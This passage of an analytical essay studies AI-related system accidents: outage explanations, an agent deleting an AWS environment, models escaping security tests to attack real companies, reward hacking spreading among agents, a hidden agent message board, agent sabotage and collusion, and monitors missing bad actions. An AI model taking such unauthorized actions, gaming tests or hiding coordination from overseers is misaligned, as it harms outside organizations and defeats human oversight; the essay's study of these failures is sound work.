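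The *Washington Sun* had reported on 18 November that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress much the same thing. It cited three unnamed people who knew about the conversations, and Stanciuc warned that her own outlet had not verified the story. One congressional official told the newspaper that organizations were pushing through "more than the system was designed for".

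A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, supported this account, telling Forlini that botched patches were linked to the NSA outage and to "the banking outages", which had affected Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase. This source is stronger than an anonymous one, and Warner's committee oversees the NSA. But his staff and the newspaper's sources may have heard the same briefing, in which case their accounts are not independent evidence.

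Other supporters were less specific. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributed "some" of the outages to a deluge of patches. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that companies' patching was at times causing short-term disruption. A source at one large bank told Reuters that the bank was rushing to deal with a wave of patches and had a lot of work left. These remarks make the mechanism more believable, but none identifies a patch that brought down a particular service.

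The claim also grew as people repeated it. The *Sun* wrote about "this week's" outages on a Wednesday, but the ground stop had happened the previous Friday. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) nevertheless listed the ground stop and the Microsoft failure among the outages to which the admission supposedly applied. The sources in the *Sun*'s report had said that people broke systems while fixing flaws that AI had found, not that AI brought down a system.

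### Ordinary cascades and coincidence

The official explanations differ. JPMorgan Chase blamed an internal software bug that delayed transactions involving other banks, and United Airlines cited a technology problem, according to *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026). The NSA attributed the "temporary degradation" of its networks to scheduled routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee on 18 November that there was no indication so far that the outages were related.

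Crosscheck's fact-check *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026) rated the main claim of the *Sun*'s story misleading because the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA had all given other explanations. This objection is good in the FAA's case but weaker for the other two, because a patch can contain a software bug and organizations often install patches during scheduled maintenance. The public statements from JPMorgan and the NSA fit a rushed patch and an ordinary mistake equally well.

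Clayton's statement also doesn't rule out a common cause. Two banks could install different fixes in a hurry and fail in the same week without any technical link between them. They would share only the pressure to act quickly, but that still counts as a common cause when predicting failures. On the other hand, Chase's bug delayed transactions involving other banks, so one failure may have looked like several because some of those banks' customers had trouble even though nothing had gone wrong at their own bank.

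The closest thing to a test comes from Downdetector, a site that collects users' reports of problems. Walker reports that it received nearly 6 million American reports in the week that ended on 16 November, the highest weekly total in a year. But over the previous 30 days it had counted only three major outages, when five is typical. The number of reports depends on how many people a failure affects, so the two figures suggest that an ordinary number of failures had hit unusually popular services.

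If rushed patching were breaking systems everywhere, the number of outages should have gone up. In the invented example, the chance of an outage rose from about 2% a month to between 13% and 24%. Downdetector's count shows no such rise. If major outages happen at random at an average rate of five in 30 days, three or fewer will occur in about one such period in four. Bunching is not very surprising either, since three events scattered at random over 30 days have about a 14% chance of all falling within seven days of one another. However, Downdetector's count covers large failures that the public notices, so a classified network would never appear in it.

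Some engineers think AI had little to do with the outages. Liz Fong-Jones, of the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the incidents had very little in common and were a decades-old kind of cascading failure. She compared them to a broken traffic light that makes cars back up and drivers turn into side streets until the whole area seizes up. The security technologist Bruce Schneier attributed the search for a common cause to people's habit of seeing patterns in coincidences.

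Fong-Jones's argument conflicts less with the patching explanation than it seems to. She said that the outages had nothing to do with writing or shipping code with AI. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, had suggested that AI coding systems could be contributing, and she may well be right to doubt that. But the patching explanation concerns code that people may have written to fix flaws that AI found. A patch would also be only the trigger, and how far the damage spread would still depend on the kind of cascade she describes.

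David Woods, the human-factors researcher whose work Allspaw applied to AI, gave Walker a third view. He sees organizations pushing increasingly complex systems to run faster and more cheaply while cutting tests and cross-checks. If so, the outages could have had unrelated triggers but a general loss of slack in common. Of the three views, his is the closest to Perrow's theory and the hardest to check, because no one publishes how much testing banks have cut.

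### What each outage supports

| Outage | Official explanation | Evidence of a link to patches for AI-found flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 12 November | Defect in a July fix, with reduced capacity and heavy traffic | None on record |
| FAA, 13 November | Faulty installation of new network equipment | None; the work was part of a modernization programme |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Internal software bug | Warner's office and unnamed sources |
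| Bank of America and Wells Fargo, the same week | Patching, according to Bank of America's chief executive | The chief executive, Warner's office and unnamed sources |
| United Airlines, 16 November | A technology problem | None on record |
| NSA, the same week | Scheduled routine maintenance | Warner's office and unnamed sources |

Even the best-supported cases in the table lack details that AWS and Microsoft published about their own outages. There is no account of which patch went wrong, what flaw it fixed, whether an AI model had found that flaw, or what the patch broke. Without those details, nobody can tell whether a bank's failure was a system accident or a component failure accident. The kind of interaction Perrow meant would be a patch that leaves its own program working but breaks another through a dependency everyone had forgotten, rather than one that follows an obvious path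 by crashing the program it was meant to protect.

The ground stop resembles the patching story in that Mullin's description of people "pushing new technology on top of really old computer systems" fits El Dorado quite well. But the new device was a replacement for ageing hardware, and its installer was not racing against attackers. Even if the *Sun*'s explanation were true of every other outage that week, it would not explain what happened with the FAA's routers.

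### How quickly to patch

Even if hasty patching does cause outages, organizations may still be right to patch quickly. Steinhauer compared patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than letting the bridge collapse. A bank suffers much less from losing its service for a morning than from losing its customers' data.

They could be more selective, though. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026. Attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%. Suppose a bank has 1,000 flaws to fix, 14 of which will attract an attack, and one untested patch in 500 causes an outage. Rushing all 1,000 patches would cause about two outages. If the bank rushed only the 100 most urgent patches and tested the rest, its chance of an outage would be about 20%, provided that testing caught any faults.

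The saving depends on whether the 100 include the 14. Bressers's figure may also understate the danger, because some attacks go unnoticed and many flaws escaped attack after users had patched them. If attackers' models make almost any flaw easy to exploit, the share exploited will rise and waiting will bring less benefit. A service that can run on a backup while staff test a patch can wait longer than one that cannot.

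American banking regulators are well placed to find out how often haste was to blame for the outages. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency has asked lenders about the impact of the outages and how they communicated with customers, according to a source quoted by The Straits Times. It could also ask which change preceded each failure, what flaw the change fixed, who or what had found the flaw, and how long staff had tested the fix. It would need the same information about patches that caused no trouble. If the patches that broke services had been tested at least as much as the ones that worked, haste would be a poor explanation for the outages.

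## AI agents as operators, test subjects and teammates

AI was at most an indirect cause of the November 2026 outages. But some companies now let AI agents change live systems, and in the summer of 2026 several developers disclosed that models had broken into real companies during security tests. In these cases the AI is one of the interacting parts, and nobody can list in advance everything it might do.

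### An agent that deleted its environment

In mid-December 2025, AWS customers in parts of mainland China lost access for 13 hours to Cost Explorer, a tool that shows their spending. The Financial Times, citing four unnamed people, reported that engineers had allowed Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, to make changes. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the newspaper said the agent had decided to "delete and re-create the environment".

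Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It described the interruption as brief and extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions.

The two accounts are compatible, because Amazon explained how a latent defect, a role with too many permissions, made the deletion possible, and the newspaper's sources explained why it happened. How much the AI mattered depends on how often an engineer with the same role and task would have deleted the environment, which neither Amazon nor the sources addressed. People do make such mistakes, as when contract workers deleted FAA files in 2023.

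TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that at least one other interruption involved Amazon's AI tools, and that Amazon has since added "numerous safeguards". Amazon said the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. According to *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, several engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents to handle each day. If they are right, Amazon was losing slack while it gave AI agents more work.

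On the public evidence, the Cost Explorer interruption was a component failure accident, because any engineer could have predicted that deleting an environment would stop whatever was running in it.

### Agents on call

Engineers at software companies take turns being on call to respond when a system fails. Boris Tane proposes that AI agents should respond first and call a person only when they meet something new, and he has founded a company on this idea. Hochstein (2026), who writes about software failures, thinks in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* that some teams will do this and that it will usually work. He sees an on-call agent as a control system, like the programs that reroute traffic, but far more complex. A controller has to be complex to handle many different situations, but complexity also makes its behaviour harder to predict.

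Hochstein expects an incident in which AI agents misjudge a problem, try to repair it and make it worse. People would join late and have to understand both the original fault and the agents' repairs, perhaps while the agents are still making changes. Even with a failover program that followed fixed rules, AWS engineers had to switch it off in October 2025 because it kept removing healthy machines.

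A hypothetical example shows why a company might not anticipate this. Suppose people take an hour to fix each of 100 incidents. Agents fix 95 of them in five minutes each and pass four to people, who take an hour each. The agents make the last one worse, and it lasts 20 hours. Total downtime falls from 100 hours to about 32, so the agents look like a success. Total downtime would still be lower if the worst incident lasted 88 hours. But the longest outage has grown from one hour to 20, and customers may care more about that than about the total.

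Nobody has yet documented an incident of the kind Hochstein describes. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment that shows one way such an incident could start. Researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they set up programs that tried to get a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Each agent was only trying to get its work done, like the programs renewing leases at AWS.

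Tane's plan depends on agents recognizing when their understanding of the situation is wrong. The 2026 security tests are the best evidence on whether they do.

### How sealed tests reached real companies

Before releasing a model, developers measure how well it can break into computers. In a common exercise, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a practice machine. Testers switch off the usual safeguards to see what the model can do without them.

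On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from such a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, describes three cases, covering six runs, in which Claude models gained access to the systems of real organizations. The two organizations Anthropic had managed to contact by then had not noticed the access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

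All four cases took place in exercises built by one outside partner, Irregular. Several conditions combined:

| Condition | Why it was there | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Live internet connection | A misconfiguration that nobody had noticed | Real computers were within reach |
| Prompt describing a simulation with no internet access | The testers believed it | Real systems looked like part of the exercise |
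| No list of permitted targets | The exercise was open-ended | Nothing marked outside companies as off limits |
| Practice target out of reach, in three of the four cases | Faults in the exercise | The model looked elsewhere |
| Safeguards off | To measure full ability | Nothing blocked the attack |
| Model that kept working for 10 to 34 hours | The task rewarded persistence | It had time to find a way |

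Like the valve indicator at Three Mile Island, Anthropic's prompt reflected what people had intended rather than what had happened. One case also depended on a coincidence, since the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. When the model Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the practice machine, it found the real company and attacked it instead.

On 5 August Meta disclosed that one of its models had also reached the internet during testing and broken into another organization. *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026) reports that Meta blamed an error by its evaluation partner. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* counted it as the third such disclosure in recent weeks. A developer that relies on outside testers is vulnerable to their mistakes, and at Anthropic a single misunderstanding with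 one partner affected four models.

### Misconfiguration or recklessness

In July Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The models had been misinformed and had done what the exercise asked. Ross McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, had called OpenAI's case a containment story, and his *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* drew the same lessons from Anthropic's case.

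On 9 September Anthropic published a longer assessment and changed its mind. It now thought the models had read the evidence with a bias towards continuing and had been reckless, meaning willing to risk harm to finish a task. It was most worried about Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before the repository removed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database.

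Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. To test whether that explained its behaviour, Anthropic's researchers showed copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run separately. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said it was dealing with real systems for only 1% of its actions.

The researchers also reran the model from the point where it committed to its plan. When they added signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. It stopped following its original route only when told unambiguously that the target was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of reruns.

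The choice of model also mattered. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 declined to take the next step every time when placed at the same point in the transcript, while Mythos 5 declined about 23% of the time. This difference suggests that the misleading prompt was not the whole explanation. But Opus 5 almost never declined when the researchers placed it in the transcript of another incident, so no model was safe in every case.

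Anthropic's revised judgement is therefore well supported for Mythos 5, and it is more believable because it reflects badly on the company. It is less well supported for the other models. Opus 4.7 knew its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and it attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. An internal research model stopped on its own once it realized its target was real, but it usually carried on when the researchers reran that moment, so it may have stopped only by chance.

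All these reruns share the weakness that they are simulations, so a model that concludes it is in one is right. In a new replica of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so real tests would probably produce lower rates.

A separate case suggests that the misconfiguration does not explain everything. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own tests, and the model still took a series of unauthorized actions. However, Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test machines had been properly isolated. The internet connection and the model's behaviour were both necessary for the accident.

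Two further results bear on Hochstein's worry about agents on call. Researchers inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40% of the time when it had taken three more steps after reading it. An instruction to stop may therefore lose its effect as an agent keeps working. Separately, Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems, itself an AI model, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, but about 50% with the model's written reasoning removed. The same reasoning misled both the model and the monitor, so the safeguard's failure was not independent of the model's.

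Anthropic had described milder forms of both behaviours in earlier safety reports, and escape from a test environment was a familiar hazard. But Anthropic had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within its bounds. Each failure was foreseeable, but nobody seems to have written down the combination, which makes these incidents fairly close to system accidents.

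### How groups of agents fail

Each Anthropic incident involved a single model working alone, whereas OpenAI's models worked together. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation recounts a talk in which OpenAI researchers described how agents set up a hidden message board, shared methods on it and cited one another's actions as a reason to continue. OpenAI cleared the board once without realizing what it was, and the agents eventually rebuilt it.

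Anderson wrote, "None of this was unanticipated," and pointed to a report from his own foundation, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), in which Hammond, Chan and colleagues warned that groups of agents could develop dangerous capabilities or goals that no single member has. They described a kind of failure but not the particular interaction, so they did not foresee the accident.

The report is more useful for sorting mechanisms. Hammond and colleagues distinguish three failures by what the agents want and what people want from them:

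- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal fail to work together.
- Conflict: agents with different goals fail to cooperate.
- Collusion: agents cooperate where people want them to compete or act separately.

They add seven risk factors that can produce any of these failures, such as private information, feedback between agents that adapt to one another, and network effects, in which a small change in one agent alters the behaviour of the whole group. OpenAI's message board was an example of collusion. Anthropic's researchers also produced collusion in a pricing game, where agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed the channel, the agents matched one another's public prices to the penny.

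### Cheating that spreads

Collusion normally requires agreement, but bad behaviour can also spread without it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent. Most sessions used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so that every correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests. An agent could act honestly by submitting a correct program that failed, or by stopping and reporting the fault. It cheated if it wrote code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass the test.

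Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could open a file that showed what its teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even in the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions explaining that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests.

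Rejecting a cheat did not always stop agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw those cheats copied them. When a cheat had been accepted, adding a line that said an audit had reversed the decision reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid's main explanation is that acceptance acts as permission. But even a rejected cheat shows a stuck agent how to pass the test.

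Vaid then arranged agents in 12 networks of 256. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, with no labels. In each network, one agent was set up to always cheat and 64 to always be honest. In the networks where the honest agents kept quiet, the share of other agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Across the experiment, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

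A rough calculation shows why the cheating spread. On average, four or five of a cheating agent's six neighbours were free to copy it. If each did so 44% of the time, one cheat would lead to about two in the next round. The number of cheats per round would shrink only if the copying rate fell below about 22%. Actual growth was slower, about 1.4 times a round, because cheating agents shared some neighbours.

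The cheating did not carry over when the same networks moved to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's tests, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another group's finding that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model, so how the models rank may depend on the setting. He also planted the first cheat in most experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

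### Nobody checks the whole

Vaid's agents worked on the same problem side by side. When a team divides a job instead, each member can do its own part well and the combined result can still be unsafe. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine on two software tasks. In each team, a manager agent split the work among eight programmer agents, and all nine used the same Claude model.

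In one task, AI agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients means treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 costs $500 each, which brings the average to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose how much safety to give up.

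With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's, a difference of about 16 of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and 5 or less for two weaker ones. In the second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore cannot predict a team's behaviour from its members' scores or from the team's behaviour on another task.

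The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task, and the gap fell to about 4 points after the researchers adjusted for those behaviours. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

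Each agent stayed within its assignment, as developers usually want. Similarly, the *Mars Polar Lander* was lost even though every part had met its specification.

### Separate agents for separate users

Srinivasan's agents shared a goal, so their failures were miscoordination. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (*Worse Together*, 2026) studied agents that worked for different people and competed for the same resource, which is closer to what Hammond and colleagues call conflict. They compared a single coordinator serving all users with a team in which each user had their own agent.

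The coordinator did better overall in all four settings. When researchers' agents shared a limited computing budget, teams that could not exchange messages achieved 7% of the best possible result with Claude Opus 5 and 2% with Claude Sonnet 5. Teams that could exchange messages achieved 30% and 12%, and the coordinators achieved 64% and 32%. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In a simulated clinic, where urgent patients needed appointments on a full calendar, Opus 5 teams had a higher success rate without direct messages (81%) than with them (70%), because they could still read shared notes.

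In a third setting, groups placed a joint order or booking through their personal assistants. One user made a particular request, such as only a side dish. In 94% to 99% of completed team runs, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order. But that agent could see the message when it placed the order in only 47% to 67% of runs, because messages arrived while it was busy. The sender had no sign that the request had not arrived in time.

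The remedies that worked differed from setting to setting:

| Study and setting | Helped most | Helped little or unreliably |
|---|---|---|
| Vaid: programming with a faulty test | Warnings from honest agents before the system accepted a cheat | Warnings after acceptance; rejecting the cheat but leaving it visible |
| Srinivasan and colleagues: software teams | A safety lead with authority over the whole program, plus a written safety specification | Mutual review; group chat; telling every agent it was responsible |
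| Paliskara and colleagues: shared computing budget | A team lead told to rank jobs by value | None: other kinds of lead and messages between agents also helped |
| Paliskara and colleagues: clinic | Instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on what other callers said | Direct messages |
| Paliskara and colleagues: group orders | Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages | Letting only a lead place the order |

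The clinic instructions raised Opus 5 teams from about 70% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. In Vaid's teams with one cheater, a single warning reduced the number of cheating agents from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second warning reduced it to 2. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Messages helped the agents that shared a computing budget, but more communication did not always help. In Srinivasan's teams, the manager was linked to each of the eight programmers. A group chat connected all 36 possible pairs of agents and still did not reliably help. Telling every programmer that it was responsible for safety did not reliably help either, although a similar rule seems to work on aircraft carriers. Sailors there drill for months and see the deck directly, while a programmer agent with one module may never run the whole program. Appointing a lead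 gave one agent a view of the whole program and the authority to act on it. A lead did not help with the group orders, because the problem there was unread messages.

### What simulated tasks cannot show

All three studies built tasks around a trap, such as a wrong test, two incompatible goals or a shortage. This made failures frequent enough to study, but the studies don't show how often agents meet such traps in real work. Srinivasan and colleagues also treat the single agent's choice as the right one. In the sepsis task, a higher safety score always costs money, so a team's lower score reflects a different trade-off. It is an error only if the single agent's judgement was sound.

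Models also did much of the measuring. They annotated transcripts, confirmed cheating and decided whether an agent had invented a claim. Paliskara and colleagues had not checked their model judges' decisions against human judgements. Most outcomes, such as missed sepsis cases and late appointments, did not depend on models' judgements.

In the security tests, Mythos 5 behaved worse when it thought it was in a fake environment. Agents in experiments may also suspect that their surroundings are fake, so they could be more careful at work than in the laboratory. They could also be less careful at work, since a model that suspects it is being evaluated may behave better than usual. The size of either effect is unknown, so the percentages are more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting how often agents will fail in use. Even that comparison assumes that suspicion affects every version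 of the task equally.

### Parts that improvise

In Perrow's account, operators could improvise, as the staff at Three Mile Island did with the coolant pumps, but equipment stayed as its designers had built it. An AI agent is equipment that can itself create new connections in a system.

The testers described the practice machines as having one puzzle, no outside links and nothing urgent, which would have put them in the safest corner of Perrow's chart. The open connection made that description wrong, and the models then found links that nobody had identified, such as a name shared by a fictional company and a real one.

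Many agents may also improvise in the same way at the same time. When Anthropic's researchers started 30 identical agents on a project, 18 of them gave their separate copies of the code the same name. Thirty people would be unlikely to do that. Differences between people provide slack, because someone may try an approach that works.

Improvisation can also reduce conflict. Anthropic's researchers gave three agents incompatible instructions for rewriting the same program, without telling them about one another. All the models they tested began to sabotage their rivals. But Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, sometimes after locking the others out, whereas most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled.

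The chart can still work if engineers place a system by what its agents have permission to reach, rather than by what the agents are expected to do. By that standard, both Kiro's role and the practice machines were more complex than anyone thought. But an agent with an internet connection and the ability to run any program can reach almost anything, so most systems that contain one would move to the complex end of the chart, where it would be hard to tell them apart.

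They would still differ in coupling, because publishing a package, deleting an environment or submitting an order takes effect at once, while a draft waits for review. The most effective remedy for the group orders loosened the coupling by adding a pause between the decision and the purchase.

Perrow's distinction between component failures and system accidents is harder to apply to AI agents. Engineers knew that models sometimes persist too long, so an incident caused by persistence could count as a familiar component failure. But a persistent model may take a different path each time, unlike a valve that sticks open. Anthropic treated its incidents as both kinds of accident. It is changing how it trains models to judge when to stop, and it has tightened controls on the environments in which they run.

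## Whether a list of threats can contain an interaction failure

The people who ran the 2026 security tests knew about most of the conditions that combined during the tests, but nobody seems to have written down the combination. Lawmakers and AI developers nevertheless manage the risks of advanced models mainly by listing those risks in advance. Some of their lists allow for failures that arise between systems, but the wording of others excludes most such failures.

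### The lists in law and company policy

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) leaves the most room for interaction failures. The code is voluntary (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*), but it gives makers of the most advanced models a way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must also compile their own list of other risks, drawing on examples that include major accidents and threats to critical infrastructure. They must consider near misses as well as serious incidents, and write scenarios for each risk they identify.

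An interaction among systems fits this process well. The chapter's open-ended list of risk sources includes "interactions with other AI models and/or AI systems", and it treats a risk's ability to set off chain reactions as a sign that the risk is systemic. However, the AI Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and Perrow's accidents grow out of small, ordinary failures. If ten utilities misjudged demand together because they shared a modest forecasting model, an older model could have caused the same harm, so the risk might not count as systemic.

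The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a law on developers of the most advanced models, is much narrower. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

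- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Suppose an AI system that balances load on a power grid misreads a failed sensor, another company's system overreacts to the change, and the blackout kills 60 people. The law would not treat this as a catastrophic risk, because neither model attacked anything, did anything that would be a crime if a person did it, or escaped control. The law can still cover interactions, since it excludes harm that a model causes together with other software only if the model did not contribute materially. A group of AI agents that broke into a hospital's computers could qualify if the harm were large enough.

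The word "foreseeable" probably excludes less than the list of three acts does. The law does not define it. American courts in negligence cases often ask whether someone could have foreseen the general kind of harm, and by that test a break-in by AI agents has been foreseeable at least since the summer of 2026. If a court required someone to foresee the exact sequence, no system accident could count as foreseeable. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions of the terms for models and developers every year, but that review does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk".

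OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to show how the company meets both sets of rules, names the same four risks as the European code and borrows California's wording and thresholds. OpenAI says these are the risks it "currently addresses". It consults outside experts and governments when identifying risks, but it describes no separate procedure for one that fits none of the four. Its older Preparedness Framework, which it still treats as the foundation of its approach, has a stricter filter. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability counts only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. An interaction that nobody has described would not be measurable, because nobody could build a test for it.

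The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in April sets thresholds in four areas: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, and automated research. Anthropic says the policy "is not designed to be comprehensive" and promises regular reports explaining how it chose which threats to assess.

Unlike the other documents, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats the unlisted remainder as a risk in its own right. Its section on misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, lists eight pathways to catastrophe. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, explains that Anthropic includes a separate term for harm that arises naturally but follows none of the eight. This term is much like the last row that Kaplan and Garrick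 added to their table of scenarios. Under the heading "Threat modeling is sufficient", Anthropic argues that the term is small. The commentary criticizes the argument as unsatisfying, because it amounts to saying that Anthropic tried hard to think of pathways and these were the best it could find.

That criticism is fair, although a developer that estimates the remainder badly still does better than one that never mentions it. The existing outside check is limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the report, so they could judge Anthropic's reasoning but could not search its systems for a ninth pathway.

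| List | Duty for risks it does not name | Would an interaction among systems count? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Search for them and write scenarios | Yes, if it is specific to the most advanced models |
| SB 53 | None | Only if a model does one of the three listed things and the harm is large enough |
| OpenAI's framework | A general process for identifying risks | If it fits one of the four categories |
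| Anthropic's policy and report | Explain the choice of threats; the report also judges the remainder for misalignment | If misalignment causes it |

Better drafting could close some of these gaps, but three arguments suggest that it could never close them all. The first is based on the definition of a system accident, the second on the number of possible combinations, and the third on the limits of what engineers know.

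### Missing by definition

No designer's list of threats has ever contained a system accident, because a system accident is defined as one that nobody anticipated. Since this follows from the definition alone, it is not evidence that such accidents are common or serious, or that a more careful analyst would have missed them.

Whether a list contains an accident also depends on how detailed its entries are. The Reactor Safety Study included stuck relief valves, but not a stuck valve that leads operators to cut off the cooling water. Similarly, the EU code's "interactions with other AI models" technically covers the hidden message board that OpenAI's agents set up, but it would not have helped anybody find the board. An entry is useful if it is specific enough to suggest a test or a safeguard. By that standard, a list can contain some interactions, but only investigation can show which.

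In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that disasters such as Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima, Bhopal and *Challenger* come from inherently unforeseeable interactions. They argue that people knew about the hazards but social, political and economic pressures kept them from acting. Perrow would have agreed about Chernobyl, Bhopal and *Challenger*, which he said were not system accidents. The real disagreement is over Three Mile Island, where the evidence is mixed because the engineer's memo described much of the sequence but never reached the operators who needed it.

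Kroll and colleagues are more convincing on the practical point that a listed hazard can still cause a disaster because nobody acts on it. An organization that only lengthens its list may therefore gain very little.

### Too many combinations

The counting argument does not depend on a definition. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts, 161,700 groups of three and 3,921,225 groups of four. An engineer working nonstop and spending one minute on each group of four would need about seven and a half years. Most of the groups are harmless, but the engineer does not know which ones.

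Software testers have the same problem, and have evidence that it is smaller than it looks. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Richard Kuhn of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and his colleagues Dolores Wallace and Albert Gallo studied recorded failures in several kinds of software and counted how many conditions had to hold at once for each failure to occur.

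| Software | One condition | Two or fewer | Three or fewer | Four or fewer | Most needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 4 |
| NASA database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 4 |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 6 |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 6 |

If no failure needs more than six conditions, testers do not have to try every state of the whole system. Each test also covers many groups at once. Suppose each of the 100 parts can be in either of two states. A group of four parts then has 16 possible settings, which makes about 63 million settings in all. A test that puts every part in a random state has one chance in 16 of producing any particular setting. After *N* such tests, the average number of settings that no test has produced is:

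3,921,225 × 16 × (15/16)^*N*

The average number of missed combinations falls below one when *N* reaches 279, so at least one set of 279 tests must miss nothing. The same calculation gives 1,592 tests for groups of six. Testers call this combinatorial testing, and it largely defeats the counting argument when engineers know the conditions, each condition has only a few settings, and somebody can tell a wrong result from a right one.

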